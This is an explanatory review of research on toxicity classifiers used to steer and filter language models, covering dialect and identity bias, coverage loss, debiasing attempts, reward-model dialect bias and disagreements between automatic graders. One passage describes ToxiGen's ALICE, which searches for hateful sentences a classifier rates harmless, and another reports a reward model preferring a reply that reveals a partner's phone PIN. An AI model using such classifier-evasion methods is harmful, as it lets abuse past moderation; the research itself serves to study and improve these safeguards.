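A classifier can also rate harmless text as toxic because of its dialect, even when the text names no group. African-American English is a variety of English that many Black Americans speak and write, with its own grammar and vocabulary. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that the Perspective API gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

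Sap and colleagues then examined two collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. The tweets had no dialect labels, so they estimated dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data to associate words with racial groups. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African-American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection, of about 25,000 tweets, and at 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one, of about 100,000. Removing every tweet that contained a given word hardly changed either correlation, whichever word was chosen, so no single slur explains them.

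The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained on these labels made many more mistakes on African-American English. Among tweets that raters had labelled harmless, the classifier trained on the smaller collection flagged 46.3% of those in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English, meaning tweets whose words the model associates with white users. The classifier trained on the larger collection wrongly flagged 26.0% and 4.5% as abusive, respectively. These rates take the raters' labels as correct. If a rater mislabelled a harmless tweet as offensive, a classifier that repeats the mistake is counted as correct, so the real false positive rates may well be higher. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) also found systematic racial bias in classifiers they trained on five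 sets of Twitter data.

Sap and colleagues tested whether the raters were part of the cause using Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. One group of workers saw only the tweet, a second also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet with its author's likely race. When asked whether an African-American English tweet could offend anyone, workers in the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

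The labels depend on what raters know about the author, but the experiment can't show which labels are right. Workers read in the extra instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when a member of a minority uses them, which partly revealed the expected answer. Sap and colleagues add that about three quarters of the workers were white and that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

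### How steering changes what a model finds likely

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, measured what happens when labels like these guide a language model. They applied four methods to GPT-2 medium:

- PPLM.
- GeDi, with a small GPT-2 as the guide.
- Filtering, which here is best-of-n with ten continuations and PPLM's classifier.
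- Further training of the language model on harmless comments, without any steering during generation.

The training data for all four came from Civil Comments, a collection of nearly two million human-labeled comments, 450,000 of which also have labels for the groups they mention. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) introduced the collection to measure bias in toxicity classifiers. Xu and colleagues left out comments that 10% to 50% of raters had called toxic, because raters disagreed on them.

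Their main measure was perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁))

A perplexity of 50 means that the model's prediction of each token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. Xu and colleagues used the steered model to compute perplexity on tweets written by people, instead of checking generated text for garbling. A high value here means that the steered model is unlikely to produce such a tweet and is poor at predicting how a user who writes this way will go on.

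PPLM raised the perplexity of harmless White-aligned tweets by a factor of 2.1 and of harmless tweets mentioning minority identities by a factor of 4.3. These factors compound with each token, so a 15-token tweet becomes about 68,000 times less likely at a factor of 2.1 and about 3.2 billion times less likely at 4.3. PPLM suppressed the tweets with identity mentions even though the Perspective API, a standard toxicity scorer, had rated them all non-toxic.

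Some of the increase is unrelated to identity. The classifiers were trained on news comments rather than tweets, and the two sets of tweets came from different sources and may differ in topic or style. Xu and colleagues' dialect test is better controlled because it compares African-American English tweets with versions of the same tweets that people rewrote in White-aligned English.

Unsteered GPT-2 already had about three times the perplexity on the dialect versions. The ratio rose to almost 400 as Xu and colleagues increased w, the exponent that sets GeDi's strength. The steering formula predicts such a steep rise. If the classifier gives the words of one dialect slightly lower scores on average, the logarithm of the ratio grows roughly in proportion to w, so the ratio grows exponentially. At GeDi's usual setting of w = 30, perplexities were nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues used 0.3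 for their other perplexity tests.

A few almost forbidden words could account for much of a ratio of 400, even if the model doesn't avoid every word of the dialect. If steering makes just one token in a 15-token tweet 10²⁰ times less likely, the perplexity of the whole tweet rises about 22-fold. But a model that avoids only a few words still can't write the tweets that contain them.

### What readers noticed

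Xu and colleagues also asked people to judge the generated text. They prompted each model with the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect, and the model continued each one for 30 tokens. Three Mechanical Turk workers compared each steered continuation with one from plain GPT-2 and chose which was less toxic, which was more fluent, which stayed closer to the topic and which better matched the prompt's style.

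All four methods reduced toxicity, but they usually lowered quality too. More than 80% of the workers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt than GPT-2's, and further training on harmless comments was the only method that didn't reduce fluency. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English, with the largest difference in how well the text stayed on topic. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation on topic half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones.

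With 50 prompts per dialect, the results for any single method are rough. The style ratings are also less reliable because the workers came from the marketplace that Sap and colleagues had used, where workers who saw only the tweet judged the dialect more harshly than workers who also saw its estimated dialect. A sudden change of topic is easier to recognise, and would be expected if the classifier penalised the way the prompt was written.

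Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training labels, because African-American English and identity mentions are more common in text labelled toxic. They tested several methods to show that the problem isn't specific to one. They did not repeat the experiment with corrected labels, which would have tested their explanation directly, so unfamiliarity with the dialect may also contribute. They expect the same problem with other attributes. For example, if a sentiment dataset is biased against a racial group, steering towards positive text will also change which groups the model writes about.

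For a case outside the laboratory, they cite a report on Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that was able to discuss Christianity but not Islam.

### Which groups lose coverage

Welbl and colleagues studied a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, which they trained on C4, a large collection of English web pages. They compared three interventions and also combined them:

- Filtering the training text: they removed documents with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 and trained a new model on the rest. The three versions kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
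- Filtering the output: the model writes up to four continuations and stops as soon as a separate classifier scores one below 0.01. If none qualifies, the program returns the one with the lowest score.
- PPLM.

The main coverage tests concern filtered training text, where the classifier acts before the model learns anything. This isn't steering in the narrow sense, but the classifier's errors still limit what the model can write about. The cut-offs are far stricter than those moderators use. A cut-off of 0.05 removes documents that the Perspective API gives a more than 90% chance of being harmless.

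Welbl and colleagues measured coverage by the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so an increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%. With the strictest filter, the loss rose by 0.90 on the most toxic web documents, as intended, and by 0.17 on the least toxic ones.

The loss also rose unevenly across groups. For Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model had nearly the same loss on women and men (3.414 and 3.412). After filtering, the loss was higher for sentences about women than for sentences about men. Filtering also raised the loss more for text about African Americans, Asian Americans and Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans.

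Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering, at 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, and filtering increased its loss the most, so poor predictions before filtering can't explain the increase. The sentences also come from Wikipedia, so they are unlikely to contain much abuse that a filter should have removed.

The dialect results agree with those of Xu and colleagues. African-American English makes up only 0.07% of the documents in C4. The original model had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in the dialect and 4.77 on White-aligned tweets, and filtering widened this gap. The Perspective API scored 27.9% of the African-American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets, so a filter based on its scores would probably remove more text in the dialect.

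### Dialect prompts under two kinds of scoring

Welbl and colleagues then used tweets in each dialect as prompts. They scored 25 continuations per prompt with the Perspective API to get the usual toxicity probability. People rated a smaller sample of 100 continuations for each model and dialect. The table shows their average rating, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), with the standard error.

| Model and prompts | Toxicity probability (Perspective) | Average toxicity (human) |
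|---|---|---|
| Original, African-American English | 0.72 | 0.11 ± 0.04 |
| Original, White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 ± 0.02 |
| Strictest filter, African-American English | 0.22 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Strictest filter, White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |

Text generated from the dialect prompts scored as more toxic on the automatic measure, both before and after filtering, but the human raters saw no clear difference. A developer who trusted the automatic scores might apply even stronger steering to users who write in the dialect, which would further reduce the quality of the text they get.

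The two measures aren't directly comparable, since one takes the worst of 25 continuations and the other averages over single ones. The human sample is also small. For the original model, the standard errors are consistent with a true difference of about 0.09 in either direction. The ratings therefore cast doubt on the gap in the automatic scores but don't prove that the two sets of continuations were equally toxic.

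Identity mentions became more common among the texts that the API still flagged. For the original model, the word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations and in 4.1% of those scoring above 0.5. With the strictest filter, it appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations. Filtering removes much of the open abuse, so the classifier's errors make up a larger share of what remains. The percentage can therefore rise even if the model doesn't write the word more often. One of the researchers read 50 examples and judged 32% harmless, 34% toxic and 34% unclear.

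### Why a small rise in loss proves little

The loss per token can stay almost the same even when a filter removes nearly all text about a group. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that generates texts until it accepts one. Let c(x) be the chance that the filter accepts text x, and suppose that it is at least e for every text. If Z is the average chance of acceptance, the probability of x after filtering is

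p′(x) = p(x) × c(x) / Z

Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least e, so p′(x) is at least e × p(x). Taking the negative logarithm and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

new loss per token ≤ old loss per token − ln(e)/n

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the increase in loss is at most 4.605/100, or 0.046. A filter might accept every text except those about one group, of which it accepts only 1%. If 2% of the model's texts were about that group, filtering would reduce their share to about 0.02%. Yet perplexity on those texts would rise by less than 5%, which is easy to overlook. Even a filter that accepted only one in a hundred million of them would add no more than 0.18 to the loss.

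The filter's effect on perplexity shrinks as the text gets longer, because its penalty applies once to the whole document and the loss spreads it over all the tokens. GeDi applies a penalty at every token, so its effect doesn't shrink with length. This helps explain the enormous ratios that Xu and colleagues found for GeDi. They reported no perplexity for their own filter because it leaves the language model unchanged. But the filter does change which texts reach the user, and the formula for p′(x) describes that change.

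The limit holds only if the filter accepts every text with probability at least e. A filter that accepts 1% of all output but always rejects some texts gives those texts a probability of zero, so the loss on them is infinite.

Welbl and colleagues also estimated the effect of choosing the best of four samples. The loss on Wikipedia sentences rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13 for each of six groups. These increases look small and similar across groups, but they caution that a filter could flag every text about actresses and still have only a small effect on the loss. A large gap in loss between groups is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small gap doesn't rule it out. Counting how often the generated texts mention each group would be a more direct check.

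### Correcting the data

One possible way to prevent these failures is to train a less biased classifier. Dixon and colleagues tried this by correcting the imbalance in their training set. They added 4,620 harmless texts from Wikipedia articles so that comments with each affected term had the same balance of toxic and harmless examples as the rest of the data. They also matched the lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short. For comparison, they trained a control classifier with 4,620 random texts added instead.

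To compare the versions, they took the difference between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, then added up these differences:

disparity = Σ |FPR − FPR_term|

The disparity fell 29%, from 74.13 to 52.94, while the random texts raised it slightly, to 77.72. With 51 terms, a single classifier can't exceed 51 on this measure, so the published totals probably add up the ten training runs, and only their relative sizes matter. The remedy barely reduced overall accuracy, as measured by AUC (the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one), which went from 0.960 to 0.959. It clearly helps, but most of the disparity remained. It also requires someone to list the affected terms in advance, and it doesn't address dialect.

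### Correcting the training or the labels

*Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested more general remedies on 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two collections that Sap and colleagues had studied. One remedy trains two models together, the first on only suspicious features, such as the number of swear words, and the second on the whole tweet. Since the first already accounts for what the swear words predict, the second should rely more on the rest of the tweet. Only the second model is used after training.

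The method reduced false positives on harmless swearing but lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7%. False positives on neutral identity mentions rose from 10.2% to 14.0% in the version that targeted only swear words. Zhou and colleagues could not target neutral identity mentions alone, because fewer than 5% of the training tweets contain one.

Their second remedy keeps only a third of the training tweets, for instance those that are hard for a classifier to label correctly or for which its predictions keep changing during training. The idea is that easy examples are often easy because of a misleading shortcut. Classifiers trained on the hard or ambiguous tweets flagged fewer harmless identity mentions and kept their overall accuracy, but they improved little on harmless swearing.

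Debiasing worked less well for dialect than for vocabulary. After debiasing, the classifiers still flagged African-American English too often and were as likely as before to rate tweets by Black authors as more toxic than tweets by white authors.

Relabelling the training data worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate tweets from African-American English into White-aligned English. If a tweet was labelled toxic but a classifier rated its translation harmless, they relabelled the tweet as harmless. A classifier trained on the new labels showed less dialect and racial bias. They present this as a proof of concept. The method depends on the quality of the translations, and it can't correct a bias that survives translation, such as a high toxicity score for the word "gay".

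### How good a corrected classifier has to be

Both groups of researchers tested the classifiers, not text steered with them. A partial correction may be enough for moderation but not for steering. Suppose debiasing raises the classifier's value for "gay" in the festival example from 0.50 to 0.80, while "local" stays at 0.95. A moderator with a cut-off of 0.5 would no longer have a problem, but at w = 30 the odds of "gay" against "local" would still be only (0.80/0.95)³⁰, or about one in 170. Even if debiasing raised the value for "gay" to 0.90, the odds would be about one in five.

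According to Welbl and colleagues, Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias concentrate on the higher scores that moderators use. But steering and strict filters also act on differences between low scores, where they can favor one harmless sentence over another. A developer who wants to steer with a debiased classifier therefore needs to test it over the whole range of scores, and preferably on the steered text too.

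### Dialect bias in newer reward models

The steering experiments of 2021 used GPT-2 medium and the 1.4-billion-parameter model, plain text predictors without the preference training that chat models now usually receive, so the exact ratios can't be applied to current systems. The underlying problem could still recur wherever the scorer is a reward model that has learned from a narrow group of people.

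Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 open reward models with up to 20 billion parameters. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse reply, and used fixed rules to translate the prompts and replies into African-American English. A good reward model should prefer the same reply in both dialects. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

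Some of the errors concerned safety. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in White-aligned English, one model correctly preferred a refusal. When the question was worded "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it preferred a reply that gave a PIN. Errors on dialect can therefore let harmful text through as well as block harmless text.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same reply in the two dialects. All 17 models gave the White-aligned version a higher average score, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. They scored it higher even when the prompt was in African-American English, so a language model trained on these scores would learn to answer that dialect in White-aligned English.

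The translations may exaggerate this preference. Speakers of the dialect rated one set of the translation rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness, and a reward model might give a lower score to any text that reads oddly. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored White-aligned English higher, nine scored African-American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. This result isn't conclusive either, because the texts were mostly tweets without prompts, which reward models don't normally score. The evidence that reward models are less accurate on dialect also comes from translated text, but it is stronger than the evidence that they generally score dialect lower.

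People also disagree about whether a model should write in the dialect at all. Mire and colleagues cite work by Finch and colleagues in which speakers of African-American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model has no identity and shouldn't use slurs that a group has reclaimed. These are reasons for caution about dialect in a model's replies, but they don't justify a model misunderstanding questions in the dialect or no longer writing about the people who speak it.

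## How text can score as harmless and still do harm

Steering also fails when harmful text gets a good score. Sometimes the score is wrong by the classifier's own definition. A hateful sentence in polite words is toxic under the Perspective API's definition, because it is disrespectful and could easily drive the people it describes out of a discussion. In other cases the score is correct, but the definition doesn't cover the harm. "Mix bleach with vinegar for a stronger cleaner" is friendly and not toxic by that definition, but following the advice produces chlorine gas.

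Making a classifier match the raters' labels more accurately corrects its mistakes but doesn't change the definition of toxicity. If no rater calls the cleaning advice toxic, a perfect classifier scores it 0. Suppose 80% of a model's output is harmless, 15% is open insults, 3% is polite hate and 2% is dangerous advice. Suppose also that steering removes everything the classifier labels toxic and leaves the rest in its original proportions.

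| Output | Unsteered | Classifier misses polite hate | Classifier matches every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| Open insults | 15% | 0 | 0 |
| Polite hate | 3% | 3.5% | 0 |
| Dangerous advice | 2% | 2.4% | 2.4% |

Even the weaker classifier cuts total harm from 20% to 5.9%. But no improvement in accuracy can bring it below 2.4%, and the dangerous advice becomes slightly more common.

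### Hate without hateful words

Implicit hate demeans a group without slurs or swearing, sometimes in a positive tone. Classifiers have few examples to learn it from. Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *ToxiGen*, put the implicit share at only 26% and 30% in two widely used collections of tweets. To provide more examples, they had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them hateful and half harmless. They prompted it with sentences from hate forums and Reddit for the hateful half, and from blogs and news articles for the harmless half.

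ToxiGen reports that 98.2% of its machine-generated statements contain no profanity or slurs. One statement that classifiers rated as neutral describes a group as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else". Three raters judged each of 792 statements, and for 90.5% of them a majority thought a person had written the text.

For about 14,000 statements, Hartvigsen and colleagues steered generation with a classifier, HateBERT. Their program, ALICE, builds several candidate sentences word by word and ranks them by the language model's log probability plus the classifier's log probability for a chosen label, weighted equally. When the prompt is hateful and the chosen label is "harmless", this is ordinary detoxification with w = 1 at each word. Hartvigsen and colleagues also call it an attack on the classifier, because it searches for hateful sentences that HateBERT scores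 as harmless.

ALICE was compared with ordinary sampling on 125 prompts. For the 62 hateful prompts, steering lowered the average harm rating from 3.75 to 2.97 on a 1-to-5 scale, and the share of sentences that people rated toxic from 67.7% to 40.3%. Steering on an imperfect score therefore reduced even implicit hate. But HateBERT misjudged 26.4% of the steered sentences and 16.8% of the unsteered ones, as expected if steering favours text that the classifier gets wrong.

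But the evidence for that increase is weak. The figures correspond to 33 errors against 21, and if the two sets of sentences were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The figures also include the harmless prompts, which ALICE steered towards the label "toxic", so they don't show how many hateful sentences passed as harmless.

Hartvigsen and colleagues then trained two existing classifiers further on their statements. The table shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

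| Test set | HateBERT, before | HateBERT, after | RoBERTa, before | RoBERTa, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialBiasFrames (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| ImplicitHateCorpus (human-written) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate (human-written) | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen (machine-written) | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Training on examples of what a classifier misses clearly helps, but far more on GPT-3's statements than on human writing. An AUC of 0.67 means a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one only about two times out of three. Part of the gain on ToxiGen may come from features peculiar to GPT-3's writing. The training labels are also unreliable, because they record which kind of prompt produced a statement, not what raters thought of it. In the test with 125 prompts, about a third of the unsteered sentences from hateful prompts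 did not strike raters as toxic.

Commercial moderation services have the same weakness. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which moderation services systematically missed implicit hate, because recognising it takes background knowledge. It also cites Mihaljević and Steffen (2022), who found that the Perspective API detects antisemitism only at a very basic level.

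### Insults the classifier has not learned

An open insult can also get a low score if the classifier has rarely seen the word. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Jurgens and colleagues (2021) tested two versions of a short English sentence on the Perspective API. The version with a Hindi insult scored 0.10, and the one with its English equivalent scored 0.97. Newly coined words cause similar errors. A sentence calling journalists "presstitutes", a common slur in Indian online debate, scored 0.18, while a version that spelled out the comparison with prostitutes scored 0.71.

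With scores like these, steering would suppress abuse in one language and leave much of it in another. If a harmless sentence has a "not toxic" value of 0.95 and the exponent w is 30, steering reduces the odds of the English insult against this sentence by a factor of about 10⁴⁵. It reduces the odds of the Hindi insult only to (0.90/0.95)³⁰, or about a fifth, of what they were. This matters for a model that writes in many languages, though little for GPT-2, which learned mainly from English.

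The Hindi comparison uses a single pair of sentences, but Ghosh and colleagues also searched for such words systematically. They took 73 million tweets from seven countries and collected words that were unusually common in the tweets the API scored as toxic. They put each word into 33 template sentences, such as "I really dislike [person]", and measured how much the score changed. A strong insult should raise the score of every template. "Presstitute" raised the scores only modestly, and "congi", a slur for supporters of India's Congress Party, hardly changed them.

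Raters from each country then judged a sample of the words. They generally found the group that included "presstitute" less offensive than the worst insults but more offensive than words with little effect on the score, but in Nigeria the groups did not follow this order. The search probably underestimates the problem because it starts from tweets that the API already scores as toxic, so it would miss an insult that appears only in low-scoring tweets.

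The API can also score text as more toxic than it is. Hartmann and colleagues cite Nogara and colleagues (2025), who found that German text gets higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages. A single threshold is therefore stricter for some languages than for others.

### How the labels differ from the definition

Judging whether a Perspective API score is wrong requires knowing what it should measure, which is less clear than the API's one-sentence definition suggests. The published definition describes a toxic comment as both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but according to Hartmann and colleagues, the instructions let raters mark a comment as toxic if either condition held.

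This difference can be large. Suppose that out of 100 comments, 10 are rude, 6 are likely to drive people away, and 4 are both. The published definition requires both traits and covers 4 comments, while the labels require only one and cover 12. A classifier that predicted the labels perfectly would flag all 12. By the published definition, 8 of those flags would be wrong, and more training on the same labels would not fix them.

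The looser rule has an advantage for implicit hate because it can count a superficially polite remark as toxic if the remark is likely to drive its target away, even if a rater doesn't find it rude. Whether a classifier is wrong to score such a remark as harmless can therefore depend on which version of the definition one uses.

It's doubtful that toxic comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent on those feeds. The same post can repel one reader and engage another, so a classifier given only the text can't predict the effect on a particular reader.

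Researchers have also used the score to measure things it was not designed for. Hartmann and colleagues report a test by Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025), who compared the API's scores with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Their measure was

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil, and recall is the share of uncivil tweets that get flagged. The best F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.33 at any threshold. If precision and recall were equal, two thirds of the flags would be wrong and the API would miss two thirds of the uncivil tweets.

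F1 also depends on how common incivility is. If a fifth of the tweets were uncivil, flagging every tweet would give the same F1 of 0.33, so the figure alone does not show how far the API beats chance. Separating classification errors from a mismatch between toxicity and incivility would require a second set of labels for the same tweets, made with Jigsaw's definition of toxicity.

Results were similar for television news. *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (2021) compared the API's scores with human ratings of 51 transcripts of PBS, MSNBC and Fox News programmes. The API could not distinguish between segments that people rated below six on a ten-point incivility scale. Its scores had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.51 for segments and 0.29 for whole transcripts. The API also rated PBS as significantly more uncivil than MSNBC, contrary to the human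 ratings.

### False claims and stereotypes

If harm is defined as bad manners, a false statement can score as harmless. Sometimes falsehood is excluded deliberately. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to rate politicians' tweets from 0 (civil) to 3, with instructions to rate the author's manner and ignore whether the claim is true. Profanity used only for emphasis counts as mildly uncivil. This is a sensible way to study political manners, but steering text generation with these ratings would favour a calm lie over a true sentence containing a swear word.

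Stereotypes can be invisible in any single text. "The doctor picked up his bag" and "The doctor picked up her bag" are both harmless, and a good toxicity classifier might score both 0.02. A model that writes "his" 95% of the time then has the same average score as one that writes each version half the time:

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.02

The highest of 25 scores is also the same for both models. Steering on this score can't correct the imbalance either, because texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. To detect the stereotype, someone has to count pronouns across many texts. Raising the score of either sentence would only make the classifier wrong about a harmless sentence.

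### Harm that depends on the conversation

The reply "Yes, most of them are" is harmless after "Are the museums free?" and hateful after "Are immigrants criminals?" Hartmann and colleagues point out that the Perspective API, like most classifiers of its time, scores a text without information about the conversation, the speaker or the person addressed. The reply therefore gets the same score after either question.

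If a scorer sees only the text x, the best it can do is to average over the contexts c in which that text occurs:

p(harmful | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) × p(harmful | x, c)

If a reply follows a hateful question in 1% of cases and is harmful only then, the best possible score for the reply alone is 0.01. More training examples of the same kind would make that estimate more precise without showing which cases are harmful. A low average is particularly misleading for a chatbot, because a user can ask the hateful question every time.

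Social scientists sometimes measure text both with and without its context. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of Facebook comments, uses GPT-4 to rate how respectful an exchange is, based on the original post, a comment and all the replies to it. To measure toxicity, it sends each comment to the Perspective API separately. Jigsaw itself worked with the Athens University of Economics and Business on a data set whose raters could see the previous comment, to study how much context matters.

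Talas and Hutchings (2023), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, found that the API scored only the first 501 characters of each text, a limit its documentation didn't mention. This hardly affects the 20-token continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but an insult near the end of a chatbot's answer of several paragraphs would not change the score.

### A broader definition with two graders

A developer could instead use a classifier that judges something broader, such as whether an answer is safe. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a classifier of this kind, based on the language model RoBERTa, to grade their detoxification method, *DSCD*. DSCD compares the next-token predictions from different layers of the model that generates the answers. It uses the differences to estimate which tokens are typical of toxic output, then makes those tokens less likely. The classifier only grades the answers,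 so DSCD does not optimise against the classifier's mistakes.

Dong and colleagues considered RoBERTa's scores inaccurate because, they argued, it responds to particular tokens from its training data rather than to the answer's meaning. They did not test this explanation directly. They also had GPT-4o grade answers, to check whether DSCD removed harm or only toxic words. The table gives the percentage of safe answers from Llama2-7b-chat, an open chat model from Meta, averaged over five measures on SafeEdit, a set of adversarial requests. DINM is an earlier method that edits the model's weights, and the DSCD results are for its more thorough version.

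| Method | Safe according to RoBERTa | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 57.5% | 42.9% |
| DSCD | 65.9% | 45.7% |
| DINM | 95.2% | 61.3% |
| DINM and DSCD | 98.8% | 63.7% |

Both graders rank the methods in the same order, which suggests that DINM, at least, brings a real improvement. But while the combination nearly solves the problem according to RoBERTa's labels, GPT-4o still labels more than a third of its answers unsafe. The gain from DSCD alone is 8.4 points with RoBERTa but only 2.9 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o percentages are consistent with samples of only about 35 to 50 answers per measure, so a gain of 2.9 points could easily be chance.

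One of the paper's examples shows that a response can contain offensive wording without harmful content. A prompt asks for ways to discredit a politician's position and tells the model to include a sentence full of swearing. With DINM alone, the model refuses, repeats the swearing and refuses again. With DSCD added, it refuses without the swearing. The second answer is more polite, but both withhold the harmful content.

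GPT-4o's scores are also only a proxy for harm, and they can be just as hard to interpret. On DangerousQA, a set of harmful questions, only one of the two graders scored the answers as safer with DSCD for each of the four models.

| Model | RoBERTa, before and after DSCD | GPT-4o, before and after DSCD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b, uncensored | 40.6% → 62.4% | 86.1% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2-7b-instruct | 86.1% → 85.2% | 67.3% → 73.3% |
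| Mistral-7b | 62.4% → 45.5% | 65.4% → 69.3% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 94.1% → 98.0% | 39.6% → 34.7% |

The changes of four to six points in GPT-4o's safety ratings could be chance, since the percentages are consistent with a sample of about a hundred questions. It is harder to explain why GPT-4o rated answers from the uncensored version of Llama 2 as safe more than twice as often as those from the version with safety training. RoBERTa's ratings showed the opposite, as one would expect. Without human ratings of the same answers, we cannot tell which grader is more accurate.

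### The case for a narrow score

A narrow score still has practical advantages, including low cost and speed. Hartmann and colleagues note that the Perspective API was free and answered in about a tenth of a second. Steering can require many scores per answer. Best-of-n needs n scores, and TIDE can use more than a hundred for a single prompt. Grading with GPT-4o was expensive enough that Dong and colleagues used it on the SafeEdit answers of only some of their models.

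Lowering the score can also reduce harm as people judge it. Welbl and colleagues found that people's average toxicity ratings fell along with the Perspective score, and the raters in the ToxiGen experiment also saw less harm in the steered sentences. A method that removes most open abuse is useful even if it does nothing about bad advice, as long as nobody takes the low score as proof that the text is safe in other ways.

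Broader definitions of harm also make it harder to label text consistently. In the ToxiGen sample, where raters judged subtle harm, all three agreed on whether a statement was toxic, ambiguous or harmless in only 55% of cases. A classifier trained on such votes would learn a less certain standard than one trained to recognise open insults.

The alternatives available at the time were not necessarily better. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Tonneau and colleagues (2025) in which the API detected hate speech very poorly in realistic conditions but still outperformed academic models. They also warn that the amount of criticism doesn't show the API was worse than its closed competitors. Jigsaw published training data, model descriptions and its own bias tests, so outsiders could find and document the API's failures, while no comparable evidence exists for the closed services.

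## Judging steered text: human raters, reused classifiers and changing scores

After steering a model, researchers must check whether its output has become less harmful. Human raters can judge this, but they are slow and expensive, so many studies use a classifier instead. Welbl and colleagues used both human raters and a classifier on the same models, and their results show where classifier scores can be trusted.

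### The human ratings

The ratings covered the original 1.4-billion-parameter model and versions detoxified by filtering the training text, filtering the output, PPLM, or a combination of these. For each version, Welbl and colleagues selected 300 continuations, each up to 100 tokens long, of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. At least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation as "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure".

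Raters saw the prompt but judged only whether the continuation added to its toxicity. In one example in their instructions, the prompt insults an invented people, the Aberwakans, but the continuation praises their folk songs and so counts as not toxic. To compute averages, the researchers dropped the "not sure" answers and counted both toxic labels as 1 and "not toxic" as 0.

Detoxified models rarely produce high-scoring text, so a random sample would have contained very little of it. The researchers took 30% of each sample from texts that scored at least 0.5 when scored together with their prompt, then gave these texts less weight in the averages. If such texts made up 3% of a model's real output, for example, they would count for 3% of the average instead of 30%.

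The average human toxicity rating fell along with the average Perspective score, and with few exceptions, versions that scored lower also seemed less toxic to people. The raters saw little loss of quality, with average ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt staying within 4 percentage points of the original model's. Xu and colleagues found larger losses, but their workers compared texts side by side, and the prompts were tweets.

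### How far the raters agreed

Welbl and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the raters' disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average difference between two ratings of the same text, and Dₑ is the average difference between two ratings picked at random from the whole study. For this calculation, "not sure" counted as 0.5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

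Alpha was 0.49 for the original model's texts and 0.48 across all models. Suppose 20% of the ratings were "toxic" and the rest "not toxic". Two random ratings would then differ 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time. An alpha of 0.49 would mean that two people who rated the same text disagreed about 16% of the time.

Welbl and colleagues describe this agreement as fair and similar to that in earlier studies. Raters disagreed partly because the instructions didn't explain how to rate sarcasm, neutral reports of crime and war, quotations of toxic remarks, or rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. Clearer rules would probably have raised alpha, but they would also have imposed one answer to some questions on which people hold different views.

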